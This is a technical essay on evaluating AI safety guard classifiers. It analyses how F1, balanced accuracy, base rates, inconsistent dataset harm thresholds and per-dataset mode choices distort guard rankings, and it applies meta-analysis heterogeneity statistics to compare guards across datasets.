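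Two models that behaved very differently got nearly the same F1. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the harmless records but missed many of the unsafe ones. Its F1 was 0.702, just 0.012 above that of the rule that flags everything. Llama-3.1-8B correctly passed only 4% of the harmless records. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that it also flagged nearly all of the unsafe ones, which puts its F1 at about 0.70 as well.

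Wang and colleagues advise against using F1 alone when correct passes matter and recommend publishing the confusion matrix. In its guard comparison, Artificial Analysis likewise warns that F1 doesn't show where a guard's errors come from.

### Datasets with only harmful items

On a dataset with no harmless items, a guard can't raise false alarms, so its precision is always 1 and F1 reduces to 2r / (1 + r), where r is recall.

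Two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the guard of the same name, lists 100 harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and 239 in HarmBench, with no benign prompts in either. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes both datasets the same way. HarmBench's designers were testing attacks on chatbots, so they had no use for harmless requests. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that they even filtered out requests with a plausible innocent purpose. WildGuard's developers then reused the prompts to test guards.

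F1 also overstates recall on such datasets, where recall equals F1 / (2 − F1), with F1 on a 0-to-1 scale. NVIDIA's NemoGuard-8B has an F1 of 75.2 on HarmBench, which corresponds to a recall of 60%, or 144 of the 239 prompts. ShieldGemma-9B's F1 of 60.6 corresponds to a recall of 44%, or 104 prompts. *AprielGuard* (2025) avoids this problem by reporting recall for SimpleSafetyTests.

These two datasets decide the order of WildGuard-7B and NemoGuard-8B in the Qwen Team's table:

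| | WildGuard-7B | NemoGuard-8B | WildGuard's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all seven datasets | 85.8 | 82.9 | 2.9 |
| Mean of the five with harmless items | 80.4 | 81.3 | −0.9 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from HarmBench, where WildGuard scores 98.9. WildGuard does flag many more of those prompts, though some of them ask for copyrighted text, which not every guard's policy covers. But HarmBench has no similar harmless requests, so it can't test whether WildGuard distinguishes harmful requests from ones that only resemble them. On the datasets that can test this, NemoGuard is slightly ahead.

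### The score for doing nothing

We can calculate from the published counts what a guard would score on the whole suite if it flagged every prompt. ShieldGemma-9B and WildGuard-7B are included for comparison.

| Dataset | Flag everything | ShieldGemma-9B | WildGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 22.5 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 47.4 | 82.1 | 72.1 |
| Aegis | 78.7 | 70.3 | 89.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 80.7 |
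| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 83.7 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 60.6 | 98.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 60.8 | 54.2 | 88.9 |
| Average | 68.5 | 70.4 | 85.8 |

(The WildGuard paper's own counts for WildGuardTest are slightly different, 946 harmless and 810 harmful prompts. Using them raises the first average to 68.8.)

A guard that ignores its input averages 68.5. The published averages in the Qwen Team's table run from 70.0 to 90.0, so the useful part of the scale is much shorter than it looks. ShieldGemma-9B beats that guard by 2 points over all seven datasets, but by 14 (69.7 to 55.9) over the five with harmless items. The seven-dataset average makes ShieldGemma look nearly worthless when it clearly isn't. Its policies are also narrower than most of these datasets, and it checks one policy at a time, which is why *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* left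 it out of the comparison.

On Aegis, flagging everything beats four of the seven guards from other developers, including both recent versions of Llama Guard. It also beats the loose mode of Qwen3Guard at every size.

The WildGuard paper reports an older and more extreme result for OpenAI's moderation service, which averaged 41.8 over five of these datasets (all but Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest). Flagging everything would have averaged 69.7. The service scored 79.0 on OpenAI's own dataset but only 9.6 on HarmBench, which means it caught 12 of the 239 prompts there. It was a poor choice for detecting requests like those in HarmBench, but anyone running a chatbot would still prefer it to a rule that blocks every prompt, despite the rule's higher average.

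### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

The obvious remedy is a metric that doesn't contain π. Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, is recall minus the false-positive rate:

J = r − f

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful items flagged and the share of harmless items passed:

Balanced accuracy = (r + 1 − f) / 2 = (J + 1) / 2

J and balanced accuracy always rank guards in the same order. A guard that flags either everything or nothing has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

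Some popular alternatives to F1 also change with the base rate. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) checked 22 metrics by changing the base rate while holding r and f fixed. Eleven stayed the same, including balanced accuracy and J. The eleven that changed include F1, precision, Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which some statisticians recommend in place of F1.

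*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gives a further argument for J. It concerns judges, meaning classifiers that researchers use to estimate how often a language model misbehaves. If a share x of the model's responses are violations, the judge will flag a share rx + f(1 − x), which equals f + (r − f)x. When two models' true violation rates differ by 10 percentage points, their flagged rates will therefore differ by 10 × (r − f) points, or 6 points if the judge has a J of 0.6. The higher the J, the easier it is to see which model is safer.

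Collot and colleagues describe two judges tested on 1,000 items with a base rate of 8.3%:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

They say that F1 picks the wrong judge. The argument above shows that this is right for comparing models, but it is less clear for blocking messages in a live product. Judge 1 catches 16 more violations and raises 64 more false alarms, or four extra false alarms per extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm.

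Each metric sets how many false alarms one more catch makes up for. Under balanced accuracy, the number is 917/83 = 11, because there are 11 times as many harmless items as harmful ones. Under F1, it is 2/F1 − 1, which is 3.2 at Judge 2's score. The trade here is four false alarms per extra catch, which is between 3.2 and 11, so the metrics disagree. Neither number depends on what the product is for. The people running a crisis service might accept 50 false alarms to catch one more message about suicide, while the makers of a tool for crime novelists might not accept two.

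Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated choices among three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that was best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew r and f independently from the full range of 0 to 1, so many of its judges were worse than guessing. Real guards are rarely that bad, and the gap between the metrics could easily differ for them.

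### When F1 is the better choice

The case for F1 is that base rates matter to the people who use a guard. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, 500 of them harmful. Guard A from the earlier example catches 475 of the harmful requests and blocks 1,900 harmless ones. Guard B catches 375 and blocks 285. Only 20% of A's flags are correct, against 57% of B's. If employees check every flag, they review more than three times as many requests with A, and most of those are harmless.

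Now suppose that only 10 of the 10,000 requests are harmful. A still blocks about 2,000 harmless requests, and it catches only about two more harmful ones than B. Balanced accuracy is still higher for A (0.875) than for B (0.86), but B now has a much higher F1 score. Most developers of an ordinary chatbot would probably prefer B too. Precision and F1 are popular in fields like cybersecurity because harmful items there are rare and false alarms cause serious problems.

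This argument supports calculating F1 at the product's base rate, which is seldom the benchmark's. The formula works for any π. Brabec and colleagues recommend measuring r and f as precisely as possible, then calculating precision or F1 for any base rate of interest. They advise against discarding items to make a test set match the real-world base rate, because that makes the measurements less precise.

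When harmful requests are rare, a small error in a guard's measured false-positive rate can greatly change its estimated precision. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 5 of 250 harmless prompts, or 2%. The 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.9% to 4.6%. If its recall is 90% and one request in 100 is harmful, its precision could be from 17% to 51%.

An evaluator could use the same method to compare a whole suite at one share of harmful items, for example by calculating every dataset's F1 at π = 0.05. This requires both r and f for each dataset, which can't be recovered from the Qwen Team's table because it gives only F1. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench have no false-positive rate, so the evaluator would have to leave them out of the average and report their recall separately. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* handles its one-sided data this way. It uses OR-Bench,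 which has a set of harmless prompts that look harmful and a smaller set of toxic prompts, and reports the share flagged in each set.

### Recall and false alarms depend on the items too

All of these remedies correct for π but assume that r and f stay the same. Baygin and colleagues state that their classification of metrics covers only changes in the class mix. Real datasets also differ in many other ways.

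For example, the scores of Qwen3Guard's loose mode on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench correspond to recalls of 95% and 97%. Its recall on Aegis can't be calculated exactly, but the two modes' F1 scores limit the possible range, because loose mode can't raise more false alarms than strict mode. If the Qwen Team used the usual 359 prompts, loose mode caught between 61% and 73% of the harmful ones. Evaluators usually count the "Needs Caution" prompts in Aegis as harmful, and loose mode probably misses many of them because it lets controversial items through.

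Disguised requests have a similar effect. About 45% of WildGuardTest's prompts are adversarial. The first version of Llama Guard had an F1 of 70.5 on the plain prompts and 32.6 on the adversarial ones, while WildGuard's score fell only from 91.7 to 85.5. The two groups may well have different base rates, but that seems unlikely to explain why one guard's score fell 38 points and the other's fell 6. Adding more disguised requests would widen the gap between these guards without changing π.

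The same goes for harmless items. A guard might wrongly flag 27% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 2% of ordinary ones. If the harmless half of a dataset contains equal numbers of both, f is 14.5%. If only a tenth of that half sounds dangerous, f is 4.5%. J differs by 10 points between the two datasets, although the guard and the base rate are the same.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* uses balanced accuracy as its main metric, and its results show how large such differences can be. One of its classifiers is a 400-million-parameter model trained on Aegis 2.0. Another is Ministral 3 8B, a general chatbot model about twenty times larger, which was prompted to act as a safety classifier but had no special training.

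| | Small trained classifier | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on Aegis 2.0 | 84.6 | 76.8 |
| Balanced accuracy on WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts wrongly flagged | 27.1% | 2.6% |

The small classifier leads by 8 points on the dataset it was trained for and trails by 8 on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts, many of them disguised. The two test sets have almost the same share of harmful items, 52.8% and 50.8%, and balanced accuracy doesn't depend on that share, so the reversal must come from the prompts and how people or models labelled them.

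## What happens when datasets draw the line for harm in different places?

Suppose two groups of annotators agree on which of any two prompts is worse, but disagree about how bad a prompt must be to count as harmful. One group labels a question about picking locks harmful, while the other reserves that label for requests to help with a burglary. A guard model tested on both groups' datasets can't match both sets of labels unless it treats the two datasets differently.

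In a simple model, every item has a severity s between 0 and 1. Each dataset has a cut-off t, and its annotators label an item harmful if s is above t. The guard estimates severity and flags an item if the estimate is above its own cut-off, c. A lower cut-off makes a dataset or guard stricter.

In this model, a guard's score depends on how well it orders items by severity and on how close its cut-off is to the dataset's. Better ordering always makes a better guard, but the cut-off is a setting, and the right one depends on whose rules the guard has to enforce.

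### A perfect guard that scores 0.80

Let severity be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let a strict dataset have a cut-off of 0.3 and a lenient one a cut-off of 0.7. Their base rates are then 70% and 30%. The guard perceives severity perfectly. If its cut-off is between 0.3 and 0.7, its scores are

F1 on the strict dataset = 2(1 − c) / (1.7 − c)

F1 on the lenient dataset = 0.6 / (1.3 − c)

| Guard's cut-off | Items flagged | F1, strict dataset | F1, lenient dataset | Mean |
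|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Switches between 0.3 and 0.7 | 70% or 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No fixed cut-off gives a mean above 0.80. A guard that ranks prompts by severity in the same way, but detects which dataset each prompt comes from and changes its cut-off to suit, scores 1.00. Even if this second guard ranked prompts much less accurately, missing 15% of the harmful items in each dataset and wrongly flagging an equal number of harmless ones, it would average 0.85 and outrank the guard with a perfect ranking and a fixed cut-off.

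The mean also barely changes with the guard's strictness. As the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of items the guard flags falls from 70% to 30%, but the mean stays between 0.79 and 0.80.

Balanced accuracy removes the base rate from the formula but doesn't solve the problem. The perfect guard's mean is 0.86 wherever its cut-off is set between 0.3 and 0.7. The best possible mean is higher when the datasets' cut-offs are closer together. With dataset cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6, the best mean F1 for a fixed setting rises to 0.90.

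### Measuring the ordering by itself

If a guard outputs a probability of harm, an evaluator can plot precision against recall at every threshold. The area under that curve, AUPRC, measures how well the guard ranks examples without depending on a single threshold. The perfect guard above has an AUPRC of 1 on both datasets. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a guard built on a diffusion language model, reports AUPRC to measure ranking ability and F1 at a threshold of 0.5 to measure practical performance.

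A classifier's F1 at a fixed cut-off can be much lower than its ranking of prompts would allow. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's paper on its text guards, lists OpenAI's moderation service with an F1 of 0.254 on ToxicChat and an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.588. With that AUPRC, F1 must reach at least about 0.46 at some cut-off. So if both figures describe the same version of the service, it ranks ToxicChat's prompts much better than its F1 suggests, and its cut-off is poorly suited to the dataset.

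AUPRC can't fully replace F1, because someone has to pick a threshold. *Granite Guardian* warns that measures covering all thresholds can mislead when a product needs a very low false-positive rate, since most of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that nobody would use.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. Compared with the best threshold, the default of 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on one dataset and by less than one point on two others. Differences in annotators' strictness probably don't explain all of this variation, because a classifier's probabilities can also be too low or too high on unfamiliar text.

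### The same prompts under three cut-offs

The cleanest test of the model would keep the prompts fixed and move only the line for harm. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called FlexBench, which has 2,000 prompts sampled from ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, WildGuardTest, Aegis 2.0 and XSTest. Annotators placed each prompt in one of five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Half are benign and the rest are split equally among the other tiers. Prompts count as harmful from the low tier up under strict labels, from the moderate tier up under moderate labels, and from the high tier up under lenient labels.

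The table gives F1 in percent, with each guard at its default setting. The second row is calculated for a hypothetical guard that orders the tiers perfectly and flags everything in the moderate tier or above, which is the best fixed threshold.

| | Strict labels | Moderate labels | Lenient labels | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | |
| Perfect ordering, one cut-off | 85.7 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 88.6 |
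| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose mode | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 | 63.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 79.0 | 74.8 | 60.0 | 71.3 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 48.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 53.0 |

Qwen3Guard's strict mode scores 25 points higher than its loose mode under strict labels and 12 points lower under lenient ones. The prompts are identical, so the difference can't come from their topics or wording. But all of these guards score far below 88.6, so their ordering is poor too, at least by the standard of FlexBench's annotators.

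Ding and colleagues then tuned each open guard's threshold to each set of labels, using separate data. Qwen3Guard's F1 still fell from 83.0 under strict labels to 67.1 under lenient ones, which they call brittleness. Some of the drop comes from the change in base rate, the share of items labeled harmful. A guard with 83% recall and a 17% false-positive rate has an F1 of 83 when half the items are harmful and 71 when a quarter are.

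The paper's own guard, FlexGuard, outputs a severity score from 0 to 100, and its performance fell only from 84.0 to 78.3. That suggests better ordering is possible, though it had learned severity from the same kind of rubric that the annotators used. The tuning also went wrong for some rivals. WildGuard's F1 for responses under moderate labels is 77.54 at its default setting but 54.55 after tuning, which is exactly the score for flagging everything at that base rate.

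### Qwen3Guard's two modes

Qwen3Guard has two cut-offs, strict and loose, and labels the items between them controversial. The Qwen Team identified these items automatically. It split the training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples so that one would flag items more readily. Each pair then labelled the opposite half, and items on which the two classifiers disagreed became controversial. The label therefore marks items close to the line for this family of models, and the procedure did not require anyone to check whether real policies disagree about them.

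Real datasets do fall on different sides of the band, though. The 8B model's F1 is 14 points higher in loose mode on ToxicChat and 15 points higher in strict mode on Aegis. The published average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each dataset, as a note under the results states. Here is what happens to all three sizes if the mode stays fixed across the seven prompt datasets:

| | Strict throughout | Loose throughout | Better mode for each dataset |
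|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 84.7 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 85.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 |

PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which has only one setting, averages 87.0, below every number in the last column and above every number in the other two. The choice of mode determines whether Qwen3Guard ranks first on English prompts, and whether its smallest version beats guards ten times its size or comes third behind PolyGuard and WildGuard.

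The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* isolates the effect with a 4B version trained without the controversial label, whose seven scores average 85.8. The comparable version with the label averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 when the better mode is used for each dataset. The label improved the average only when the mode was chosen separately for each dataset.

The Qwen Team says it switches because the datasets have different policies. It argues that counting controversial items as unsafe "better matches the dataset's stricter safety policy" on Aegis, while OpenAI Moderation has more permissive guidelines. The other guards' scores fit this explanation fairly well. WildGuard and PolyGuard score about 90 on Aegis and 72 to 74 on OpenAI Moderation, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma-9B score 70 to 72 on Aegis and about 80 or more on OpenAI Moderation. But Llama Guard 4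 does worse than Llama Guard 3 on both datasets, which a change in strictness wouldn't explain.

The choice of mode matters much less for responses. Qwen3Guard's 8B model averages 83.6 in strict mode, 82.4 in loose mode and 83.9 with switching. All three are higher than the 79.9 of the best rival, WildGuard.

The team hypothesizes that prompt datasets disagree more because annotators treat borderline prompts in different ways. Some "trust but verify" and don't label a borderline prompt harmful, because they expect the chatbot to answer it safely. Others want to prevent harm at the source, so they label the prompt harmful whatever the likely answer. This is plausible, but it would mean that the annotators are answering different questions, not just applying different thresholds to the same one.

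In practice, malicious prompts usually don't lead to harmful responses. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and model responses from 6,000 prompts. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of the pairs were harmful. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, and for 159 of those, exactly one model did. An annotator who trusts the chatbot to respond safely therefore has to have a particular chatbot in mind.

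### When is it fair to choose a setting for each dataset?

A company that installs a guard knows its own rules and can choose the mode that suits them. Using one mode for every dataset would understate how well the guard can serve that company. On this view, 90.0 is an estimate of how well the guard performs for a user who always picks the right mode.

The Qwen Team picked the modes by looking at the test scores. Compared with strict mode throughout, the whole gain comes from using loose mode on ToxicChat (13.9 points) and OpenAI Moderation (12.5 points), and a real user would have to know in advance that loose mode was right for those two. This is a bigger problem than luck, since there are only two modes to choose from and the differences are large. A company could probably choose the right mode from a small labelled sample of its own traffic. A product that serves several groups with different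 rules, and can't tell their requests apart, would have to keep one mode.

A fair comparison also requires that all guards have the same freedom to adjust to each dataset, which they don't in the Qwen Team's table. Most guards in it have one setting, but ShieldGemma's scores on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation are identical to those in Google's own paper, which reports "optimal F1", the score at the best threshold for each dataset. For OpenAI Moderation, Google's team also gave ShieldGemma OpenAI's own category definitions. Both adjustments, along with the overlap in categories, probably contribute to ShieldGemma's lead on that dataset. Google's paper reports a plain F1 for WildGuard because WildGuard gave only yes-or-no verdicts.

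Developers of newer guards have mostly treated Qwen3Guard's modes as two separate competitors. Wang and Li (2025) do this in *OpenGuardrails*, while arguing that users should be able to adjust a guard's threshold continuously. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from another team at Alibaba, also lists the modes separately, and uses one threshold for its own guard on all prompts. Ding and colleagues also list the modes separately on public datasets, but tune FlexGuard's threshold wherever a dataset has validation data. The table shows how Qwen3Guard-8B would have done in each comparison under the Qwen Team's rule.

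| Comparison on prompts | Developers' own guard | Qwen3Guard, better fixed mode | Qwen3Guard, better mode for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li, 6 datasets | 87.1 | 84.3 | 88.3 |
| Ding and colleagues, 5 datasets | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.7 |
| *YuFeng-XGuard*, 10 datasets | 82.8 | 78.1 | 81.9 |

(Ding and colleagues print 84.0 for FlexGuard, but its five scores average 84.2.)

In two of the three comparisons, whether the new guard beats Qwen3Guard depends on the rule for choosing modes. YuFeng-XGuard leads whichever rule is used, so its result is the most convincing of the three.

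*Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a security filter for language models, uses a stricter procedure. Using predictions on data held out of training, it considers the thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless items and picks the one with the highest F1 for all datasets. It then calculates the threshold each dataset would have needed for the same false-positive rate and reports the spread. Readers get the score at a setting someone could deploy, and a measure of how much the datasets differ in the threshold they need. Guard comparisons would be better if they reported every guard's score at both a fixed threshold and a tuned one, with the tuning done on separate data.

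### Do guards learn each dataset's conventions?

A guard might also switch cut-offs without anyone choosing a mode. Several datasets in the suite come with training data, and a guard trained on several of them could learn to label prompts strictly in one style and leniently in another. The styles aren't hard to tell apart. For example, the texts in OpenAI Moderation come from a web crawl and don't read like requests to a chatbot.

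Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, ran the most useful experiment on this, although they were mainly studying whether guards benefit from reasoning before a verdict. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on either WildGuardMix or Aegis 2.0, using 5,000 examples or the whole training set. These are the F1 scores on prompts:

| Training data | WildGuardTest | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation |
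|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, 5,000 examples | 86.9 | 84.9 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| WildGuardMix, all | 88.2 | 83.8 | 72.5 | 79.3 |
| Aegis 2.0, 5,000 examples | 87.0 | 84.4 | 74.9 | 79.6 |
| Aegis 2.0, all | 83.4 | 85.7 | 74.2 | 78.1 |

With 5,000 training examples, the choice of dataset makes almost no difference. When each guard is trained on its full dataset, it outscores the other on the matching test set, by 4.8 points on WildGuardTest and 1.9 on Aegis 2.0. The two guards stay within 2 points of each other on the two datasets that neither trained on. Moving from 5,000 Aegis examples to the full set raised the guard's score on Aegis by 1.3 points and lowered its score on WildGuardTest by 3.6.

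A guard seems to learn a general concept of harm early in training and the patterns of a particular dataset later. The home advantage on Aegis 2.0 was 7.4 points for responses.

 

These results are limited because each row for a full dataset comes from one training run and the datasets differ in more than their labels. WildGuardMix also has more disguised requests. Sreedhar and colleagues stress that the two fully trained guards have nearly the same average on prompts, 84.6 and 84.2, but this average hides the home advantages because the suite contains both test sets. A suite with only one of them would favour the guard trained on the matching dataset.

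YuFeng-XGuard's results on responses show how this can affect a ranking. Its developers took their harm taxonomy from the S-Eval benchmark and used its data as a foundation for training. On seven sets of responses, one of them from S-Eval, the 8B version averages 85.7, while Qwen3Guard-8B averages 82.6 in loose mode and 83.6 in strict mode. Without the S-Eval set, Qwen3Guard's loose mode ranks higher, averaging 85.9 to YuFeng-XGuard's 84.9.

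*DefVerify* (2024) trained hate-speech classifiers on several datasets, then tested them on examples built to check each part of the dataset's stated definition. The classifiers did much worse on these examples than on the ordinary test sets. They had learned which texts tend to get the label, but often not the rule that the annotators were supposed to follow.

### Policies that training did not cover

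If guards rely on familiar conventions, they should do worse under new rules. Sreedhar and colleagues tested this with two benchmarks of custom policies, one that includes bans on financial and tax advice and another with settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as a game that permits slurs. WildGuard's average F1 fell from 83.2 on the standard datasets to 68.8 on the custom policies. The Llama model with no guard training scored 77.4 on the standard datasets and 78.8 on the custom policies, where it beat WildGuard by 10 points.

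The same Llama model scored 84.5 on the custom policies when it was trained on WildGuardMix with the policy included in its instructions, so WildGuard's training data doesn't seem to be the cause. WildGuard's input format has no place for a policy, so it never received the changed rules.

*LPG* (2026) presents a guard that reads a written policy. The paper compares guards on datasets outside their training and marks the exceptions. GuardReasoner-8B has the highest score on WildGuardTest, 89.2, but is marked as having trained on that benchmark's data. On PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether records of web agents break a given policy, Llama Guard 3 scores 59.5 and ShieldGemma-9B scores 34.7. The paper attributes these low scores to the guards' fixed taxonomies. But GuardReasoner also has a fixed taxonomy and scores 77.6, almost level with LPG's 77.9, so that can't be the whole explanation.

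Training on a benchmark's own policies helps mostly on that benchmark. When *UniGuard* (2026) added PolicyGuardBench's training policies to its data, its guard's score on PolicyGuardBench rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but the guard's scores on two other benchmarks barely changed.

### Harms that don't fit on one scale

Under the severity model, datasets differ only in their cut-offs, so everything that a lenient dataset labels harmful must also be harmful by a strict dataset's rules. Evaluators can check whether this holds. Suppose dataset A covers sexual content but not fraud, and dataset B covers fraud but not sexual content. A labels an explicit story harmful and a phishing email harmless, and B does the reverse. A's labels fit a severity scale only if the story ranks above the email, and B's fit only if the email ranks above the story, so no single scale can fit both.

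Changing the cut-off doesn't help when datasets disagree about which categories are harmful. Suppose two datasets each contain 20% sexual content and 20% fraud, with the rest harmless by either standard. One counts only sexual content as harmful, and the other counts only fraud. A guard that recognises both categories perfectly and flags both has an F1 of 0.67 on each dataset. Making it less strict about both lowers its score. To score higher, it would have to ignore a different category on each dataset, and a strict or loose mode doesn't specify which.

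The relabelling projects suggest that datasets commonly differ both in their cut-off for harm and in their idea of what harm is. In the *Protect* collection, 97% of changed text labels went from fail to pass, much as would happen if someone had raised the cut-off. The students who relabelled WildGuardMix changed similar numbers of labels in each direction, which could reflect different ideas of harm or the difficulty of the prompts.

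Guards don't have a single cut-off either. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems disagreed markedly on identical sentences, and they disagreed more about some groups than others. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark built from policies in many domains, shows similar variation between types of risk. One guard scores 0.83 on one risk category and 0.22 on another, while a second guard scores 0.63 and 0.69 on the same two. Making the first guard stricter in every category probably wouldn't make it behave like the second.

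Even FlexBench, which puts all harms on one scale, has to stipulate which harms are equally severe. Under its rubric for prompts, a message that expresses an intention to hurt someone, without naming a method, is at level 2. So is a message with two pieces of personal information that could help to identify someone. Annotators can apply these rules consistently, but another platform could reasonably rank the two messages differently.

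## What do the statistics of meta-analysis say about the spread between datasets?

When datasets disagree about which harms count and where harm begins, one guard can score higher than another on some datasets and lower on others. NVIDIA's NemoGuard-8B has a higher F1 than WildGuard-7B on three of the seven prompt datasets and a lower F1 on the other four. WildGuard's average is 2.9 points higher, but we can't tell from that difference what to expect on an eighth dataset.

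Medical researchers use meta-analysis, a set of statistical methods, to combine the results of different trials of a drug and measure how much they vary. The same methods apply to guards if we treat each dataset as a study and the F1 difference between two guards on that dataset as the study's result. Differences work better than raw scores because some of what makes a dataset easy or hard affects both guards and cancels out.

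### One true difference or many

Let y be the difference that an evaluator observes on a dataset, and s its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from testing on a limited number of prompts. The simplest model assumes that the two guards have a single true difference, θ, which is the same on every dataset:

y = θ + sampling error

Statisticians call this the common-effect or fixed-effect model. The mean estimates θ, and each dataset gets the weight w = 1/s², so precise results count for more.

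The random-effects model allows each dataset to have its own true difference. These true differences follow a distribution, usually assumed to be normal, with mean μ and standard deviation τ:

y = the dataset's own true difference + sampling error

Each dataset's weight is now 1/(s² + τ²), and the weighted mean estimates μ, the centre of the distribution of true differences. The true difference may not equal μ on any dataset. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012), in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, complain that reviewers draw the same charts for both models, although the two means estimate different things.

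Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, think it is reasonable to assume a common effect for, say, flawless studies of one physical constant, but seldom in medicine or social science. The assumption seems no more reasonable for guards, given how differently the datasets label harm.

These seven differences come from the F1 scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The report gives no standard errors, so the ones below are rough calculations from the F1 scores and the number of harmful prompts. These standard errors are probably too large, because they are calculated as if the two guards' mistakes were independent.

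| Dataset | NemoGuard's F1 minus WildGuard's | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | +4.8 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | +8.9 | 2.3 |
| Aegis | −8.0 | 2.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | +6.1 | 1.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| HarmBench | −23.7 | 2.5 |
| WildGuardTest | −7.3 | 1.5 |

The common-effect mean is −1.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to just below zero, an apparent small lead for WildGuard. But SimpleSafetyTests gets 38% of the weight, more than any other dataset, even though it has only 100 prompts. Both guards get nearly all of those prompts right, which leaves little room for sampling error, so the dataset's result looks precise.

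The random-effects mean is −2.8, and its weights are almost equal because τ is much larger than any of the standard errors. The unweighted mean that guard developers publish is therefore close to what a random-effects analysis would give them, but they don't report τ.

### Q, τ² and I²

The usual starting point for measuring the spread is Cochran's Q:

Q = Σ w(y − ȳ)²

Here w is 1/s² and ȳ is the common-effect mean. Q is the sum of the squared distances of the results from their mean, measured in standard errors. If sampling error were the only source of variation, Q would average about k − 1, where k is the number of datasets. For the seven differences that would be about 6, but Q is 159.

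Researchers often use Q to test whether there is any heterogeneity, meaning variation in the true results. According to slides from a Cochrane workshop (Cochrane is the main international organisation for medical reviews), the test tends to miss real heterogeneity when there are few studies and detects heterogeneity too small to matter when there are many. Higgins and colleagues call the test unimportant, because some heterogeneity is nearly always present and the useful thing to know is how much.

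The between-dataset variance τ² answers that. A common estimate takes the excess of Q over k − 1 and converts it back to the original scale:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

If the result is negative, the estimate is zero. For the two guards, τ² is 76, so τ is 8.7 points of F1. Subtracting the average sampling variance from the plain variance of the seven differences instead gives a τ of 11.1. Both methods are reasonable, and a gap this large is normal with so few datasets.

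τ is in the units of the result, so a τ measured in F1 points can't be compared with one measured in, say, log odds. Higgins and Thompson's *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002) proposed I² as a measure that depends neither on those units nor on the number of studies. It is the share of the total variation in the results that is due to heterogeneity:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

For the two guards it is 153/159, or 96%. Nearly all of the variation in the table would remain if the guards were tested on more prompts of the same kinds.

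### What to expect on an eighth dataset

Higgins and colleagues argue that a prediction is often the most useful result of a meta-analysis, since people review research in order to use it somewhere else. Their 95% prediction interval gives the range in which the true result of one new, similar study should fall:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, and t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which makes the interval wider when there are few studies. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the choice of k − 2 as an ad hoc way to allow for uncertainty in τ².

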